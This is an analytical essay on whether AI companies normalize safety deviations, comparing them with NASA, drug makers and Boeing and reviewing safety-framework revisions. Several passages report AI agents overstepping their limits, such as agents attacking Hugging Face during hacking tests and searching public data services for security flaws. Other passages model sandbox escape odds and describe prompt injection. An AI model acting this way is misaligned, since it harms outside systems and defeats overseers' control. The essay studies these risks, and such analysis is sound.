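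*Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Companies may have learned a good deal in that time while newcomers with untested rockets kept the average high. Still, anyone who expects failures to make an industry steadily safer has to explain why the rate has not fallen significantly.

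Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied how long the effect of a serious error lasts. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, they drew a theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies, which is a stronger test than testing it on NASA itself. Their data covered every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. According to Avnet's *Never Again…*, which one of the researchers wrote, 33% of these 146 companies had a serious drug error in that period.

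Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* reports that after an error, companies ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results. They also applied for significantly fewer patents. The effect on safety then weakened, and the companies turned to other goals, which led to new errors. UT News' *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) lists reasons that companies forget, including staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, investors' demands and the absence of recent errors.

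Some of this weakening may be sensible. A company that stopped developing new drugs after every error would deprive patients of treatments, and one that has fixed the fault can reasonably relax some emergency measures. Larger trials are also only a proxy for safer drugs. The study supports the narrower conclusion that precautions fade even when the danger remains.

If AI developers behave like these companies, the stricter rules that OpenAI adopted after July 2026 are now at their strongest. A useful test would be to check in two years, after many releases without incident and some staff changes, whether responders still pause a run when they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

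### Underestimated models in overestimated sandboxes

The most dangerous inference an AI developer can draw from a clean record is that a sandbox that contained the last model will contain the next. How secure a sandbox is depends on the abilities of the model inside it, so a developer who underestimates the model will think the sandbox is more secure than it is.

A small error in estimating a model's ability can lead to a large error in estimating its chance of escape. Suppose an agent has to complete five difficult steps in a row to escape. If a model manages each step 20% of the time, about one attempt in 3,100 succeeds, and 100 independent attempts have a 3% chance of at least one escape. If the next model manages each step 40% of the time, about one attempt in 98 succeeds, and the chance of an escape in 100 attempts is 64%. The company would probably have seen no escapes with the first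 model. Even if it had tested the sandbox against every attack that model tried, it could still be likely to lose control of the second.

OpenAI's leaders attributed the Hugging Face incident partly to underestimation. They said so only afterwards, and underestimation is easier to admit than negligence, but other forecasters had underestimated too.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd had been more optimistic about progress than most people and predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

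Todd found that leaders of AI companies were the exception and had expected slightly too much. This makes OpenAI's explanation more puzzling, though not necessarily false. An executive can correctly predict that models will improve very fast and still not consider what that means for one software service in one test environment. Mathematics scores and sales figures also don't measure whether an agent can get through a particular barrier. Todd's results cover a single period of fast progress, so the many wrong forecasts may largely reflect one shared mistake. The results are a good reason to leave a wide margin when designing a sandbox, but they don't establish how wide.

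### Does stated doubt change decisions?

AI companies can reply that they are much more open about their doubts than NASA's managers were. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published doubts about their own safety judgments. This is an advantage, because outsiders can press a company about a weakness it has admitted. NASA's managers, by contrast, left little to discuss when they put the risk at 1 in 100,000. Feynman suspected that they either wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding or sincerely believed the figure.

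But the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters also wrote that more erosion was possible and that the damage was not desirable, and then approved the next flight. A written doubt can even make it easier to proceed, because people can answer later objections by saying that the reviewers have already considered the problem.

Psychological experiments also give reason to doubt that stating a principle is enough to make people follow it. Aiyer and colleagues found that people judge decisions by their results. In their experiment, participants rated a physician's choice of a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The outcome shifted ratings by about 0.64 standard deviations even among participants who said outcomes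 should not count, although the estimate for this smaller group is rough. An executive may likewise sincerely write that a year without disaster proves little and still be reassured by it.

AI companies have a mixed record of acting on doubts. Doubts led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 and Anthropic to delay a recent model's training. OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, but after bad test results rather than general uncertainty. In 2025, OpenAI admitted that its confidence rested partly on its models' limitations. This implied that it should watch more capable models more closely, yet it ran the July 2026 hacking tests without its usual monitors.

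Doubt is more likely to affect a decision if a company states in advance what evidence would remove it. Suppose a developer decides to give agents wider access only if they break out of the sandbox in fewer than one run in 1,000. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 runs without a breakout, with the new model and the new access, and someone has to check each run. If one of those runs has a breakout, the upper bound on the breakout rate rises to about 1 in 630, and the agents do not get wider access. The figure would apply only to conditions like those in the test, but the developer could no longer rely on an older model's good behavior instead.

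One NASA group worked in this spirit. Programmers checked the shuttle's flight software piece by piece, and a separate team then tried to find faults in it as if it were the customer. The group treated every error found in testing as serious and traced its origin, and unexpected errors had turned up only about six times. Feynman considered this work of the highest quality. He learned that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

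## Whether the patterns recur

The programmers who checked the space shuttle's software treated every error as serious, while the booster project at the same agency came to accept a known fault. A few well-documented disasters therefore can't show how common dismissed warnings, misleading metrics and overconfidence are, even within one organization.

People who say that such mistakes keep happening may mean only that the patterns appear in many failures. Case studies can support that claim if investigators look for the same signs each time. To show that the patterns make failure more likely, investigators need to compare failed projects with ones that went well. To show that organizations repeat their mistakes after a warning, they need a record of what the same organization did before and after the warning.

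### Thirty-three papers on normalized deviance

The broadest evidence that the normalization of deviance appears in many industries comes from Sedlar and colleagues. In February 2021, they searched four academic databases for that term and for "risk normalization". From 147 distinct results, they kept 33 papers on safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen concerned healthcare and nine energy and process industries such as oil, nuclear power and chemicals. The other ten covered aviation, rail, firefighting, food processing or industry in general.

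The papers describe similar behavior in different jobs. Some clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before the anesthetic had worn off, to free the operating room sooner. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Train drivers routinely made some journeys entirely under caution signals, so the signals no longer meant much to them.

Sedlar and colleagues sorted the explanations into seven themes: people getting used to risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings. All seven appeared in each main group of industries, but how often they appeared varied. Getting used to risk came up in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 on healthcare. Production pressure came up in 11 of the healthcare papers. Medical staff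 often said they broke a procedure to spare patients discomfort, which is a different motive from meeting a production target.

Most of this evidence is weak. The review lists 13 conceptual papers, seven case studies and only five papers based mainly on interviews, focus groups or observation. None of the papers is described as comparing accident rates between organizations that tolerated deviations and those that did not. The reviewers did not grade the papers' quality because the usual grading tools do not suit conceptual work.

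The search also favored papers whose authors already thought the idea applied. Someone who studied a refinery that had followed its rules for 30 years would have had no reason to use the term. The review is good evidence that specialists in many industries recognize the pattern, but it does not measure how often the pattern occurs or ends in disaster. One of the reviewed papers reports that shortcuts rarely cause serious process safety problems and often help a plant meet its targets. If that is typical, most deviations are harmless, which is why people come to accept them.

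### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents might seem a better source, because they include failures that nobody selected to illustrate a theory. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, groups press reports and other public accounts by incident so that developers can learn from earlier failures. Repeated failures are easy to find. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day because users had got it to post abusive messages. Seven years later, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot and again found out after the launch how it behaved when users pushed it.

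But a database built on press reports reflects what journalists notice. A chatbot that threatens a newspaper columnist will get an entry, while a program that wrongly rejects a few benefit claims may not. The totals also rise as more people use AI. If a product's users grow from 10 million to 100 million and its reported incidents from 20 to 100, the rate per user has halved. Outsiders seldom know whether an employee had warned the developer, so these databases are better at showing repeated failures than repeated dismissals of warnings.

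Specialized collections have a related problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents departed from their rules. They warn that their record is "selected by disclosure" and cannot be used to estimate how often such behavior occurs. Much of the record comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which searched for incidents and published what they found, so a developer that never searched its transcripts would appear to have fewer.

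Their collection suggests that the agents' behavior was not confined to hacking tests. An independent laboratory found that, as early as March 2026, agents doing ordinary data retrieval had looked for security flaws in public data services when the normal route failed. This is evidence that the fault recurs in models, but not that managers repeatedly ignored it.

A better reporting system would help only if people used it. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, who write about AI companies, recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one for American aviation. Sedlar and colleagues describe a hospital whose online reporting system was so awkward and slow that common problems went unreported and became part of everyday practice.

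### The argument that AI laboratories are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies. It compares the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. It draws four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and argues that all four now operate at once in AI laboratories.

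Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure has shifted the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Their evidence is thin because they mostly cite general work on AI races, including a 2014 book, rather than particular decisions. OpenAI's handling of its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update is better evidence.

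"False assurance from prior success" means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The paper argues that when an AI model passes its tests and causes no known harm, this seems to validate both the model and the tests, and that each such release makes stricter standards harder to justify for the next one.

Three Mile Island is the historical example of structural secrecy. Operators there had become used to handling small faults informally. When a valve stuck open, their instruments gave confusing readings, and the information they needed did not reach the people who could have used it. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in the safety researchers who have left AI companies in public protest. That is a poor example, because Jan Leike, one of those researchers, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time, so they knew his view. The security responders who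 had never heard of the agents' message board are a much better example.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. AI companies likewise write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. Independent oversight of them is weak but not clearly eroding, because they started with almost none and now face new state laws and admit some outside evaluators.

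Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work rather than how often they end in failure. They acknowledge that companies learning under difficult conditions could also lose researchers and revise their safety policies. "Consistency is not proof," they write. They also concede that AI companies are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness helps if the organization stays the same.

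Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, made a narrower argument in December 2025 that is easier to check. Willison (2025) quotes him at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that language models do not reliably follow instructions, especially under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the model reads. Vendors still let models take consequential actions based on what they read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies gradually become less careful or drop human checks because "it worked last time". He argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

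This example has an advantage over a general argument about laboratories. Security engineers had a rule against letting untrusted input trigger important actions before chatbots existed, so a departure from it is visible without waiting for a disaster. But the quoted argument doesn't include a history of decisions. A vendor may have knowingly accepted the risk from the start because customers wanted the product, in which case the risk didn't gradually come to seem normal. Someone could test Rehberger's claim by listing, for each version of a product, which actions still needed a person's approval and why the vendor dropped that requirement for the others.

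The 2026 break-ins support his broader point that months without a known attack are weak evidence of security. They do not directly confirm his warning, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without hidden commands from an outsider.

### Do safety frameworks follow evidence or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test that uses public documents. If companies are learning, their safety frameworks should change in response to new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more entrenched.

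The table below applies this test to the main revisions at three companies. "Unclear" includes revisions that tightened some rules and relaxed others.

| Date | Company | Main changes | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; extended the testing interval from three months to six | Unclear | Frequent deadlines had crowded out thorough tests |
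| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels; made some safeguards depend on other companies | Unclear | Some safeguards help little unless the whole industry adopts them |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to design the next level's tests in advance | Unclear | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion under the framework; added a clause on relaxing safeguards if a rival lacks them | Looser | Other policies cover persuasion; a rival's release could change the overall risk |
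| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insiders from a security standard | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at that level |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments | Stricter | New research on manipulation and misaligned models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone; added Risk Reports and outside reviews | Unclear | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments and safeguards too hard to achieve alone |
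| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic | Defined the AI research threshold more exactly; confirmed that it may pause at any time | Unclear | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None given |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To match the threat more closely |
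| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the AI research threshold; guaranteed fewer employees the full Risk Report | Looser | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Expanded monitoring and began rewriting the framework | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |

Three revisions in the table are looser, three are stricter and six are unclear, so the table does not show a steady loosening. But counting gives a small change in wording the same weight as the removal of a promise to pause, so the individual revisions matter more than the totals.

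In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. In another area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required between current models and a dangerous level of ability. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

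This looks like normalization of deviance, since staff missed a standard, nothing bad happened and the company relaxed the standard. Anthropic says the three-month deadline had led teams to test often instead of well, and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. That is plausible, and the company published the lapses itself. But NASA also recorded technical reasons for its waivers, so Anthropic's openness doesn't establish whether it was learning or normalizing deviance. Better tests after the change would be evidence of learning.

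The May 2025 revision suggests that a company's own launch date may influence its rules as much as a rival's does, a cause that the proposed test leaves out. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first put that standard into force, although the timing does not prove that the launch date influenced the change.

**The promise to pause.** *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic unconditionally not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite ended that commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons, which only partly concerned competition. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models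 were available before the results. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards in the old policy might have been impossible for one company to achieve.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". The company was responding to competition it expected, which a comparison of dates would not show.

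Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that it abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, argues that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Even if he is right and the new policy is more realistic, it is less useful for stopping a release, because a company can miss an aspirational goal and carry on.

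Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to detect the start of runaway progress, became harder to reach in 2026. In April, the company specified that the threshold meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not just in researchers' productivity, which might double without doubling the rate of progress. In July, it added that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

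Both clarifications make sense for a threshold about acceleration, and they made it harder to reach. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing with financial regulators that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

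The November decision counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep moving the threshold. Still, when a company redefines a limit it is approaching, outsiders have trouble telling whether it has clarified the limit or weakened it. Anthropic could reduce that doubt by applying both the old and new definitions for a year.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its framework as current. A researcher who coded only the framework's text would miss the pause, one of the strictest steps the company has taken.

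In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. His essay is evidence that a leading company can slow its releases. It came after the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's own incidents, so it also fits the idea that companies respond to safety information.

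The companies' stated reasons show the influence of both learning and competition. OpenAI's expanded monitoring is the clearest case of learning, because OpenAI tied it to an incident and to evidence about a particular model. Competitors were a factor in the February 2025, April 2025 and February 2026 revisions, each of which made some of a company's safeguards more conditional. All three companies now have such conditional provisions, which matches the prediction about normalization.

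Dates alone would add little evidence that a competitor's release had caused a revision. If rivals released 20 important models a year at random times, any given revision would have about an 81% chance of coming within 30 days after one of them, even if the company paid no attention to its rivals. Researchers would need internal drafts to establish the cause.

The test also doesn't distinguish between people gradually ceasing to see a deviation as a deviation, which Vaughan described, and a company openly trading safety against competition. Anthropic did the latter when it publicly explained that it was giving up a promise because of what others might do. Even if that was a bad decision, the revisions are better evidence that competition weakens safety commitments than that AI companies have stopped noticing danger.

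### The cases nobody investigates

All of these sources have the same weakness. Writers usually choose a case because something went wrong, then look back for a warning. They rarely count warnings that someone heeded, objections that executives overruled without harm, or false alarms.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases and 20 cause serious harm. Investigators find that executives had overruled a safety objection before 18 of those 20. Their reports on the 20 would be the same whether executives had also overruled objections before 882 of the 980 harmless releases or before only 98. In the first case, the rate of serious harm is 2% with or without an overruled objection. In the second, it is about 16% after an overruled objection and 0.2% otherwise.

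The bias can also understate the problem. A company has no reason to publicize a dismissed warning if nobody has linked it to the damage that followed, and employees who sign confidentiality agreements may stay silent. The true number of harmful dismissals could therefore be higher or lower than the public cases suggest.

Even well-known AI cases vary more than a list of scandals would imply:

| Case | Warning beforehand | Reassuring metric | Overconfidence | Later correction |
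|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | Manager's email; tests continued | No evidence that one decided the matter | Yes, in a single operator | Second operator and emergency braking |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's own, heeded | None | No | Full release after nine months |
| Bard, 2023 | Testers and risk reviewers, overruled | None known | Unclear | None documented |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI's, according to anonymous sources | None known | Likely | Limit on conversation length |
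| Cruise crash, 2023 | None known | Collision rates | Likely | Recall of 950 vehicles |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Unclear; staff described rushed tests | None known | Unclear | None documented |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' doubts, overruled | A/B tests and ratings | Yes | Withdrawal and promised sycophancy tests |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Safety staff's, according to anonymous sources | None known | Unclear | Limits on editing pictures of people |
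| OpenAI–Hugging Face, 2026 | Emails and a June alert; tests continued | None known | Yes | Wider monitoring and outside assessors |
| Anthropic's four test incidents, 2026 | Milder behavior in audits | Audit results | Likely | New test scenarios |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers', heeded | None; tests supported the warning | No | Release canceled |
| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | Company's own concerns, heeded | None known | No | General releases paused |
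| Waymo, to June 2026 | None known before release | Injury crash rate, a direct measure of harm | Little sign | Recall over school buses |

Only the GPT-4o update clearly combines a dismissed warning, a misleading metric and overconfidence. There is strong evidence of dismissed warnings in the Hugging Face incident, but no known score that reassured the executives. Cruise had favorable statistics but no known warning about the specific fault. The three patterns can reinforce one another, as they do in the invented company, but they often occur separately.

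GPT-2, GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's pause and Waymo do not fit the usual pattern, but they cannot serve as a control group because they too became known for unusual reasons. The table's 13 cases also leave out ordinary releases, such as one that a manager delayed for two days while an engineer fixed a bug. These releases may be far more common than the kinds of cases the table includes.

### Repeating a mistake after a warning

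The Columbia accident is strong evidence that an organization can repeat a pattern even after a famous disaster. BP is another case, since British regulators had told it before the Texas City explosion to track major accident risks separately. Neither case shows how often organizations fail to learn, and the statistics on rocket launches do not settle that either.

Among AI companies, OpenAI has the most relevant public record. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to act on qualitative warnings even when its metrics looked good. Employees say that when they later raised concerns about monitoring, executives cited the release schedule. The two cases are only partly alike, because the promise was about launches and the later warning was about security during testing. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the pattern recurring.

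Repetition alone is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a company makes 40 major safety decisions over two years and has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a warning each time, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least twice. The second mistake would not show that the company had learned nothing from the first. It might have cut its error rate from 20% to 10% and still made another mistake.

The best evidence would be how often such mistakes happened before and after a reform, and OpenAI now has several reforms to examine. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's use of isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use and further protections after release. The rules for its embedded assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures respond to known weaknesses, but listing them does not show that people will act differently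 when the next alert arrives shortly before a launch.

### A study that would count every objection

A better study would begin before anyone knew the outcome. A company would log every safety objection to a release, including those that staff later withdrew. Each entry would state the danger, the evidence for it, how likely the objector thought it was, and what executives decided and why. The log would also include releases that nobody objected to. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the managers' chain of command. A company that did this would need little extra paperwork for the study.

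Before each release, outside researchers would define what counted as serious harm or a near miss and how long they would watch for it. The people who judged the outcomes would not know whether anyone had objected, which would limit hindsight bias. The researchers could then calculate how often objections were right, how often executives heeded them, and how often serious harm or near misses occurred without a prior warning.

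This comparison would show whether objections predict harm, but not whether overruling them causes it. Reviewers object more often to dangerous releases, and executives probably act on the most convincing objections. To separate these effects, a company could investigate every serious objection and randomly choose which minor ones get an extra week of investigation. The share of those minor objections that proved correct would indicate how many of the unchecked ones pointed to real dangers.

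The study would have to be large if it counted only serious harm. Suppose such harm follows 4% of releases made after an overruled objection and 1% of other releases. Researchers would need about 425 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If near misses were ten times as common as serious harm in both groups, a study that counted near misses would need about 32 releases in each. Several companies together could reach that number within a few years, particularly if they included ordinary updates.

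The log might also lead staff to hold back objections that a lawyer could later read in court, or to file dozens to protect themselves. Keeping the log outside the company would reduce the fear of punishment. American pilots similarly send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than to the agency that can suspend their licenses.
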